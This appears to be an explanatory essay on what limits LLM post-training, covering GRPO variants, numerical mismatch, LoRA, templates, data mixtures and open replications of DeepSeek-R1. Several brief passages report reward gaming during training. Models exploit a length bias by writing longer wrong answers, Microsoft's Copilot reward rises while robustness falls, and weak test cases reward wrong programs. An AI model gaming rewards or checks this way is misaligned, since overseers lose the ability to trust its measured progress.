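The NanoGPT contest shows how the scarce input can change as work proceeds. METR estimates that early contributors spent about $200 of labour on each 1% gain, mostly borrowing existing techniques. From the nineteenth record on, a 1% gain cost about $2,500. Across the contest, an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a borrowed one. A well-read newcomer could therefore have done well at the start, but later contributors had to invent new techniques. These figures are rough because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of working hours. They also exclude the work of inventing the borrowed techniques.

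Both contributors felt that their intuitions and tools had improved with experience, but the remaining ideas had become harder to find, and neither found improvements faster overall.

The budget matters too, because agents tend to make quick gains and then slow down. METR estimated that Opus 4.8 and a person would achieve the same improvement on a budget of about $3,300, with the agent better value below that amount and the person better value above it. The estimate falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. Results from an experiment that gives agents ten hours may therefore be a poor guide to a project that lasts six months.

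### Buying know-how with compute

A trainer who lacks both a recipe and a good theory can still run experiments. Suppose there are eight possible learning rates, four data mixtures and two ways to order the stages, and each trial takes 100 GPU-hours. Trying every combination takes 64 trials, or 6,400 GPU-hours. A cleverer trainer might vary one choice at a time. This takes at most 14 trials, or 1,400 GPU-hours, but could miss the best combination if the choices affect each other. A trainer with notes from a similar project might need only two trials. In this example, compute, intelligence and know-how can substitute for one another.

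Real projects use a lot of compute this way. The *Olmo 3* report (2025) explains that the theory of post-training is less developed, so the team ran each stage several times to find the best settings for its base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and ablations, took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for the Olmo 3 models, excluding synthetic data generation. Development's share was above 91% in every post-training stage. For direct preference optimization it was 97.1%, or about 33 GPU-hours of development for each GPU-hour of final training.

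These figures show how much the team had to find out. Someone who inherited the resulting settings could skip much of that work for the same base model. A more intelligent trainer might also have reduced the work by choosing fewer and better experiments, which is Whitfill and Wu's main reason for thinking that labour can replace compute. Their reason for doubt is that even good ideas eventually need testing in expensive runs.

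How much compute matters also depends on the price of a trial. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, and the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A team whose ablations each take 10,000 GPU-hours would probably answer differently.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers lead to different expectations about what experiments and laboratories' experience will show:

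| Comparison | Experience is the limit | Intelligence is the limit | Compute is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, with and without a recipe | Large gain from the recipe | Small gain | Gain only from the trials it saves |
| Stronger agent, no recipe | Small gain, especially on tasks newer than its training data | Large gain, even on those tasks | Small gain at the same budget |
| Same agent, many more GPU-hours | Slow gain, as it repeats other people's mistakes | Small gain, as it chooses poor experiments | Large gain |
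| Outside team with an incomplete published recipe | It gets stuck on the missing details | An able team works them out | It succeeds if it can afford the trials |
| Novice with the best AI against a practised team with a mediocre one | The practised team wins | The novice wins | Whoever has more compute wins |

A mixed result would also show how the value of good recipes will change as models improve. Their value will rise if a recipe helps strong agents more than weak ones, because know-how and intelligence are then complements, and fall if it helps strong agents less, because the two are then substitutes.

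Lim and colleagues favour the explanation that agents stick with a plan after it has stopped working. This doesn't fit neatly into any column. It counts as a shortage of intelligence, because planning is part of trainer intelligence as defined here. But if the explanation is right, more time to reason won't fix the problem, though a single instruction to change course might.

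## The details that decide a training run

One line of code can make a post-training run succeed or fail. Several of the most important lines are now public, often with an account of how somebody found them, and these accounts are evidence about what limits a trainer. A clever newcomer could have worked out some of the lines from the mathematics, but others took long searches, and people found the rest by accident.

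### GRPO with four answers

Much of the open work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the reward an answer is likely to get, then compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

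Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the model tries the problem about the baker four times and only one attempt reaches 89. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The published formulas contain only "std", which could also mean the version that divides by 3 instead of 4. Software that uses that version produces 1.5 and −0.5.

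Training adjusts the model to increase the following objective, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜAᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

Here G is the number of answers in the group and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the trainer makes several updates from one batch. Increasing J makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

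Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, the objective gives no further reward for raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once it has risen by 20%, or for lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has fallen by 20%. The original objective also penalizes drift from the starting model, but many later recipes omit this penalty.

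### Two divisions too many

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that GRPO divides by two things it shouldn't.

One detail is how the objective treats the length of an answer. Suppose one wrong answer is 200 tokens long and another is 2,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but the objective divides it by the number of tokens, so each token gets a push of −0.0029 in the short answer and −0.00029 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

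The other is the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 attempts at a question are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if only 1 is right, it is 0.24. Dividing by the smaller number gives the harder question roughly twice the weight. Questions that are nearly always right get the same boost, so training puts the most weight on questions that are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25. When they trained a small model with each method, Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, had written longer answers as training went on, and many took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Some of the extra length may have come from dividing by answer length.

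They found the correction by insight, since deriving the update from first principles shows that neither term belongs in it. The length error looks like an accident. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and all five did. They guess that the mistake spread through programmers' experience with pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

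The practical gain was modest, though. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scaling the advantages, including Dr. GRPO's, and all three performed about equally well.

### From 30 points to 50

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University took a more practical route. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, applied plain GRPO to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. DeepSeek had reported 47 from reinforcement learning on the same base model, and Yu and colleagues suspected that its paper had left out important details. They then made five changes, keeping each one as they added the next:

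| Change | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| Clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| Token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The software cuts off any answer that reaches the maximum length and by default penalizes it, even if the reasoning was good but unfinished. *Overlong filtering* leaves these answers out of the update.

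*Clip-higher*, used by Yu and colleagues, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. With both limits at 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum. Unlikely tokens therefore stay unlikely, and the model's attempts at a question become nearly identical.

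*Soft overlong punishment* replaces a sudden penalty at the maximum length with a gradual one that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full size at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point of reward.

*Token-level loss* averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so a token counts the same in a long answer as in a short one. It addresses the length term that Liu and colleagues criticised, but keeps the division by the standard deviation. The paper that describes it is dated four days before theirs.

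When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and such questions take up more of each batch as the model improves. Yu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards these questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with both right and wrong answers.

The final score beat DeepSeek's with half as many training steps. The gain from each change is less certain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 1 or 2 points from what appears to be a single run could be luck. Yu and colleagues value the token-level loss mainly for steadier training. The order in which the changes were added also matters, since dynamic sampling might have added more or less than 8 points if it had come first.

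Most of the changes began with a symptom that Yu and colleagues noticed in their graphs and then explained. That took a kind of insight that depends on knowing what to watch. The paper doesn't derive numbers like 28%, so they probably came from trial and error. Yu and colleagues also admit that changes they had good reason to expect would help often didn't. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) has since made it easier to see how the ideas are related, by treating all three methods as different uses of the group's standard deviation.

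### One model, two programs

Most of the computing in RLVR goes into generating attempts. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs did only this. Trainers therefore use one program built for fast generation and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights and do mathematically the same calculation. But they add numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they go, the results of long sums differ slightly.

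Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in a blog post that the resulting differences can be large, with one program giving some tokens a probability of 1 and the other giving them a probability of 0. The update assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, but in effect a slightly different model did.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect of this mismatch using a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. With the ordinary generator, a 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps and then collapsed, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching generator and everything else unchanged, the score rose to 0.534, so the mismatch alone can ruin a run.

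It can also do so without warning. In another run from the same paper, which used GRPO, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. Trainers often watch a measure called KL divergence to see whether a model is changing too fast, but with one common setup of the calculation, KL divergence stayed almost flat throughout the decline.

People have proposed a surprising number of remedies:

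- Yao and colleagues multiply each update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the token-by-token form of this correction adjusts for the choice of the next token but not for the text that led up to it.
- The Chinese company MiniMax used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues tried this, the highest success rate they projected for their recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61.
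- Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, consider the 32-bit layer insufficient and blame the number format BF16. After 1, the next number that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in the older format FP16. They switched to FP16 with a few lines of code, and training became much more stable.
- For models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records these choices during generation and repeats them during training.

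The list was still growing in October 2026, when *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) proposed making the two programs round at the same points. It also cites a competing paper that, according to its title, fixes the problem with a simple learning-rate schedule.

The mismatch was an accidental side effect of making generation faster. Qi and colleagues' remedy is closer to insight. BF16 became standard because it can represent very large and very small numbers, which keeps pretraining stable, and people kept using it for reinforcement learning, where precision matters more. As with the division by length, they went wrong by keeping a habit that had worked well in pretraining.

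### The factor of ten

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to post-train a large model. The trainer freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product modifies it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets the size of this add-on, called an adapter, and α is a constant. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, reports in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on typical post-training data if the trainer gets a few details right. The most important detail is the learning rate, which works best for LoRA at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In its documentation, the *lora primer*, the company warns that people often forget to change the rate when they switch methods.

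Thinking Machines found this number by trying a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models, where the best fit was a factor of 9.8. The researchers also tried to derive the factor and got the model's hidden size (the width of its internal representation) divided by 2α. For a hidden size of 4,096 and the usual α of 32, that gives 64. A clever trainer who trusted this derivation would have set the rate more than six times too high. For runs of under about a hundred steps, early evidence suggests a factor of about 15 instead of ten.

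Other details about LoRA came from reasoning. In a reinforcement learning run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, every attempt supplies roughly one bit of information, which is whether it was right. The run therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. From this the researchers expected tiny adapters to work as well as full fine-tuning, and the adapters did so in their experiments.

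Theory may be starting to help with the learning rate as well. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a mathematical framework that predicts how the best rate changes with the size of the adapter. If its predictions hold up, a trainer could calculate what Thinking Machines had to find by experiment.

### The wrong template

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds each message, including markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. O'Reilly explains in an introduction to post-training that a model learns to respond to particular sequences of tokens, and that leaving out the markers gives it a sequence it has rarely seen. Even a space after a colon can change the tokens and therefore the reply.

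Liu and colleagues measured how much a prompt template can matter before any reinforcement learning. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B five sets of maths problems. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with the template designed for Qwen's maths models, and 0.0% with the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Templates helped the Llama and DeepSeek models they tested, as is usually expected with base models. They suspect Qwen did better without one because its developers included questions joined directly to their answers in the pretraining text. They noticed the effect by accident while checking which models could answer questions at all.

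A template can also make a training run look better than it is. In a similar test on a smaller Qwen model, reinforcement learning brought the score to around 40% with any of the three options, given suitable problems. The run with DeepSeek's template had started from 7.9%, so its gain looked enormous, but much of the training only repaired damage the template had done. Even an experienced trainer who hadn't tested the base model in other formats could mistake this for a very good recipe.

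### Healthy dashboards

Failures are harder to see in a system that does many things at once. *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* (Challapally, 2026) describes training models that use tools, read documents and moderate content in Microsoft's assistant Copilot. In one case, the average reward rose steadily while the models became less robust and failed more often at long tasks. The team didn't notice for two weeks because the dashboard looked healthy.

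Challapally's team used a reward that combined many kinds of behaviour into one number, and training improved whichever kinds were easiest to score. Encouraging more varied attempts, the textbook remedy, didn't work. The team instead spent the first 30% of training on things a program could check, such as whether a tool call had the right format, and then gradually added judgements of quality. The idea was an insight, but the team found the 30% figure by search. 10% was too short, and 50% wasted time on skills the model had already mastered.

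In another case, learning stalled although the average reward was still creeping up. The cause showed up in a quantity called the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Each weight w reflects how much more or less likely the current model is to produce an attempt than the version that wrote it. Four attempts with equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. If one attempt has a weight of 10 and the other three have weights of 1, the ESS is 13² / 103, or about 1.6, so one attempt dominates the update. In Microsoft's runs, the ESS fell below 20% of the batch size around epoch 60, and learning stalled around epoch 95.

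Challapally calls this "obvious in retrospect", and it follows from the formula, but the team found it only after a stall that it couldn't explain with its usual measurements. Its first repair, adding difficult failures to the batch, restored the ESS but made learning worse. Near misses worked better, because the model could learn from them what success would have required. The account comes from one engineer and uses illustrative graphs instead of production data, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, but an agent that had read it would at least know to plot the ESS.

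### Tuning a data mixture

All the skills in a mixture share the same weights and the same training budget, so improving one can damage another. Suppose a trainer starts with 40% maths, 30% code and 30% conversation, and the model scores 60, 50 and 70 on tests of the three. Raising maths to 60% and cutting the other two changes the scores to 66, 46 and 62. The model now has fewer conversations to learn from, and it has started using the numbered steps of maths solutions in everyday replies.

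The trainer then tries something in between, or better-chosen conversations, and runs all the tests again. In practice the process is mostly search, often with small models or short runs because full-scale runs cost too much. Someone also has to decide whether 6 points in maths are worth 8 in conversation, which depends on who will use the model. This trade-off is one reason to train separate specialists and combine them afterwards, as several laboratories now do.

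The proportions in the file can also differ from those the model effectively learns from. At Microsoft, small changes to the mixture caused disproportionate changes in behaviour, and some families of tasks improved while others got worse. Challapally traced this to the length of the attempts. A coding task might take 100 tokens or 2,000, and the variance of an attempt's contribution to the update grows roughly in proportion to its length. About 5% of the attempts supplied most of the update. Dividing each attempt's contribution by the square root of the attempt's length, and by a measure of how noisy its data source was, made the system much less sensitive to the mixture.

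So some of the apparent need for delicate tuning came from a fault in the weighting, which someone who understood it could fix. But a model can also lose one ability by practising a similar one. When Microsoft trained agents only on six-step tasks, they succeeded 25% of the time at that length and 8% at 25 steps. Lengthening the tasks gradually, as textbooks recommend, failed on every schedule the team tried. Mixing lengths from the start gave success rates between 22% and 32% at every length.

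### Ceilings and speeds

Most of these findings concern one model, one dataset and one budget, so a trainer can't be sure that a fix from a short run will still help in a long one. Khatri and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to make this predictable. They fitted the following curve to the model's success rate R on held-out problems as compute C increased:

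R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 0.4 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.5 after 12,000 and 0.56 after 36,000. If better settings double B, the model reaches 0.56 after only 12,000 GPU-hours, but it still can't pass 0.6 without a change that raises A.

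Khatri and colleagues compared training choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Almost none of its ingredients were new. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a performance ceiling of 0.645, and performance levelled off near 0.65 by 100,000 GPU-hours.

The loss function, numerical precision, batch size and maximum answer length could all change the score at which a run levelled off. Loss averaging, advantage scaling and the order of problems mostly changed how quickly it got there. A larger batch scored lower early on but higher by the end, so a trainer who compared only the scores of short runs would have wrongly chosen the smaller batch.

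Whether a choice changes the ceiling or only the speed of training can depend on the rest of the recipe. In the starting recipe, DAPO's loss function had a much lower ceiling than a newer one, CISPO. When Khatri and colleagues put DAPO's loss back into the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling was about the same and training was only slower. The 32-bit last layer likewise made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped a larger one. The comparison is also a little unfair to DAPO, because the version Khatri and colleagues tested didn't refill batches, a step that had come with DAPO's biggest gain.

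ScaleRL came from systematic search, and publishing it let anyone copy a good deal of what had been private know-how. Producing such knowledge still takes a lot of compute. Each check that removed one ingredient from the finished recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours, so an agent with ten GPU-hours can read the results but can't repeat any of the checks. The work also provides little evidence about mixtures. One run on maths and code together followed smooth curves for both, and Khatri and colleagues left other proportions to future research.

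*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a follow-up from October 2026, suggests that the method has limits even for a single skill. It found that most runs end long before the curve flattens, and that a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, also fits them very well. A trainer with a modest budget may therefore be unable to tell whether a change has raised the ceiling or only sped up progress towards it. In maths, the forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, but they varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier.

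## What open replications needed beyond the published recipe

When outsiders try to repeat a laboratory's published post-training recipe, the result is a rough natural experiment. The outsiders have the document but not the experience behind it, so whatever they must find out for themselves is know-how missing from the document. The experiment is rough because outsiders usually also have fewer GPUs, different data and a different base model, and because groups that fail rarely write about it.

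### The price of a recipe

Ai2's Tülu 3 is the best documented project of this kind. Lambert answered questions about it in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The work ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, and the team had two earlier versions to build on. It evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from its own experimental runs. About 80% of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, where a run took less than a day on 8 or 32 GPUs. About 19% used the 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days each. Only a handful used the 405-billion-parameter model, which occupied 256 GPUs for several days at a time.

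The project kept between 100 and 600 GPUs in use for four to five months, or roughly 300,000 to 2 million GPU-hours if they ran around the clock. Scores rose quickly at first and then flattened, and the team trained many models in the last few weeks.

Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. More than twenty people wrote the Tülu 3 paper, but Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply its approach. If so, the team could write down most of what it learned, and the paper is very useful to its readers. But this is one person's estimate, and those engineers presumably already know how to train models.

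Ai2 reused the recipe for its OLMo 2 models, which followed about a month after Tülu 3. When Timbers asked on Interconnects how the team had got from one to the other, Lambert answered, "We just applied the recipe." But both came from the same institute, where anyone with a question could ask a colleague, so OLMo 2 is poor evidence of how well the recipe works for people who can't consult its authors.

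Olmo 3, the first reasoning model in Ai2's Olmo series, took much longer. It came out in November 2025, ten months after DeepSeek-R1. Lambert considers that slow for adding reasoning to the Tülu 3 recipe, as the team did, but thinks it would have been fast for rebuilding DeepSeek's recipe, which was harder but could have produced a better model. Timbers found the turnaround respectable compared with other places. Lambert blames the delay on the same organisational limits that kept the recipe simple, and Timbers doesn't attribute it to missing knowledge either. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the researcher who led the model's post-training for code describes doing a lot of other work at the same time, which fits Lambert's explanation.

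### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek-R1 was a much harder test for outsiders, because many of them wanted to repeat it and none had worked on it. The pipeline begins with a side product. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The result, R1-Zero, was very good at maths but hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output to start the main model, which went through four stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for each one:

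| Checkpoint | Training stage | AIME 2024 (maths) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (user preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
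| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

After the first SFT stage, the model scored 19 points lower in maths than R1-Zero. A trainer who didn't know that the next stage would recover most of those points might well have abandoned the plan.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a technical report in January 2025. About a week later Hugging Face, which hosts open models, announced a project to reproduce the work. Its announcement, *Open-R1*, noted that DeepSeek had not explained how it curated the reasoning data and had released no training code, so nobody outside knew which hyperparameters worked best.

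A later, expanded version of the paper gives many of these details, including the clipping limit ε. The usual value is 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so the objective could keep rewarding a useful token until its probability was eleven times what it had been. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the setting as crucial, because a lower value cuts off the learning signal from many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable.

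Hardly anyone would have guessed from the January report that DeepSeek had set its clipping limit to 10. The DAPO team noticed the same problem and fixed it differently, with an upper clipping limit of 0.28. Without knowing DeepSeek's number, they still beat its score on a smaller model.

The expanded version also describes how DeepSeek made the few thousand readable solutions. DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results again. An outsider can now copy the procedure but would still have to hire annotators.

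### Repeating the reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a run that outsiders could afford to repeat. By March 2025, two open replications, DAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), had beaten DeepSeek's score. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* did better on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps.

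Its method was PPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The important choice was a setting called λ, which governs how much each token's advantage depends on the predictions of PPO's second network compared with the reward that finally arrives. With no discounting, the final reward's direct contribution to a token k steps before the end is

λᵏ × (final reward)

With λ at its common default of 0.95, a token 100 tokens from the end gets only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, of the reward. A reasoning answer can run to thousands of tokens, so for nearly all of them the training signal comes only from the second network's guesses. Those guesses are poor because the model may later retract what it has just written. With λ at 1, every token gets the full reward.

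*Open-Reasoner-Zero* used PPO with λ, a parameter of generalized advantage estimation (GAE), set to 1. The expanded DeepSeek paper reports a small experiment that supports the same setting: PPO was considerably worse than GRPO at the default of 0.95 and nearly as good at 1. Anyone who trusted the default would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for reasoning, though they could have predicted the better setting by working through the GAE formula.

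These replications were quick, but they repeated only a fairly small part of the R1 project. DeepSeek's 32B run was a comparison on another developer's base model, and perhaps not a carefully tuned one. R1's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is about twenty times larger. The amount of work in a training step also depends on the batch size, so a tenth of the steps need not mean a tenth of the compute.

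### Repeating the distilled models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models trained by SFT on R1's output (distillation). Hugging Face planned to reproduce these first, then the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the full training process from base model to finished model.

Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025, according to its *Open R1* project page. The resulting 7B model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's. It was also slightly ahead in science and coding, but behind on an easier maths test (89.0 against 93.5). Maths alone had gone much faster, and by 10 February Hugging Face had reported that models trained on its maths data matched DeepSeek's. Most of the next three and a half months went into code, science and a mixture that combined them with maths.

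The page never marks the second and third steps as complete. *Open R1*, a snapshot from the software index ecosyste.ms taken about a year after the project began, shows that nobody had added code for seven months.

A March 2025 progress report, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), lists what the team had to learn about training code models on R1's output:

- *Packing.* To save time, trainers often join examples end to end and cut the result into equal chunks. With R1's long solutions, this can put a question in one chunk and its answer in another. Models trained this way could barely solve any of the test problems. Part of the effect may have come from training on C++ and testing on Python.
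- *The learning rate.* For most of its SFT work on Qwen models, the team had found 2e-5 good enough. Here 4e-5 was much better, and each doubling was worth almost 10 points.
- *An opening tag.* The trained model reasoned at length about programming problems but answered "What is 1+1?" in its old style, with no reasoning. The remedy was to begin every reply with the tag that opens the reasoning section. DeepSeek's own distilled models do this too, and the team only then saw why it might have bothered.
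- *Memory.* At 32 billion parameters, training crashed on anything longer than about 20,000 tokens, even on 16 machines. A more economical optimizer raised the limit to 22,528 tokens, which still cut off 9% of the examples.

Most of this is what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge. Each item fits in a sentence, and DeepSeek's engineers could have told Hugging Face all of them in one conversation. The 4e-5 learning rate has since become close to common knowledge. Hugging Face used it again for its final 7B model, and a separate academic project chose it in 2026.

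A more serious problem was that public collections of programming problems lacked the harder test cases needed to check solutions automatically. The contest site Codeforces displays only test cases of up to about 500 characters, so the collections contain just the short, easy ones. Hugging Face took seven problems where R1's program had passed every public test and submitted the programs to the site. All seven failed, so reinforcement learning with those tests would have rewarded wrong programs.

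DeepSeek had met the same obstacle, according to its expanded paper. It had a language model write programs that generate new tests, discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known incorrect solutions. Hugging Face planned something similar in March, and its project page now offers generated tests. A paragraph describing the method in the original report would have saved Hugging Face from having to devise its own.

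Such surprises also happen to teams following their own recipe. Hugging Face's training playbook for SmolLM3, a small model it built later, describes restarting pretraining after about a trillion tokens because of a bug in how the team had set random seeds across GPUs. The team had noticed that the new model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor at the same point in training, a comparison that a first-time trainer could not have made.

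### When the test differs

A replication also needs to measure performance the same way as the original, which proved hard. DeepSeek estimated accuracy from 4 to 64 answers per question but didn't specify how many it used for each benchmark. When Hugging Face tested DeepSeek's released models, it mostly got within a few points of the published figures, but the 70B model scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0. If Hugging Face had trained that model itself instead of testing the same weights, it might have spent weeks looking for a difference in training to explain the gap.

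DeepSeek reported that its 7B model scored 49.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Hugging Face measured 50.5. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports 33.2 for the same model and uses that score as the baseline for a new model that scored 53.7. Most of that 20-point lead may come from differences in test setup.

### A thousand experiments on data

*OpenThoughts* is otherwise the most thorough public attempt to work out what DeepSeek left unsaid about data. Fifty authors ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each they built a dataset of 31,600 questions and answers, changed one choice, fine-tuned the same 7B model and tested it. Four successive versions show the progress:

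| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 69.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 51.3 | 38.0 |

The last version came out in June 2025, less than five months after R1. It used a newer teacher model and 1.2 million examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000, so it is more an improvement on DeepSeek's recipe than a copy of it.

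Several findings were surprising. The team tried 62 sources of questions, and the best source for code beat the worst by 17 points, averaged over all the tests, but no clear pattern separated good sources from bad. Questions written by a language model did about as well as questions written by people, and one of the best sources was a forum for code golf, a game in which players compete to write the shortest program. Two good sources beat a more varied mix of sixteen by 5 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored 23 points higher on one of the science tests.

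Removing wrong answers didn't help either. *Data and Environment Curation for Post-training LLMs* (Sathiamoorthy, 2026) points out that comparing the unfiltered maths dataset with the filtered ones is unfair, because the unfiltered one was twice as large. (Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, one of the project's senior authors, runs the data company Bespoke Labs.) But a random selection of the same size as the filtered data also scored slightly higher than answers a GPT model had checked (41.6 against 40.0). Hugging Face found that strict checking gave a large advantage early in a run (0.72 against 0.61 on a maths test after 40 steps), but most of that advantage later disappeared.

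It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted these results by reasoning alone. Perhaps a weaker model teaches better because its solutions are easier to imitate, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain afterwards. Here the trainer seems to need either to run the experiments or to have someone else's record of them.

### The same exercise for agents

A year later, some of the same people repeated the exercise for models that act as agents, for a similar reason. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that the DeepSeek V4 paper is more than 50 pages long but has two paragraphs on the training data.

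They ran more than 100 experiments and compared 95 sources of tasks. Each SFT run took 160 GPU-hours, so the fine-tuning alone must have taken at least 16,000 GPU-hours, not counting generation and testing. Training Qwen3-32B on the final dataset of 100,000 examples raised its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The best earlier model with open data, from NVIDIA, had reached 40.9% with 264,000 examples.

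Some lessons from the first paper carried over. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five candidate teachers on these benchmarks but produced the worst student. The choice of tasks again mattered most. Scores on a test of fixing real software bugs ranged from 0% to 32% depending on where the training tasks came from. A reader of the first paper would have known to test both the teacher and the task source.

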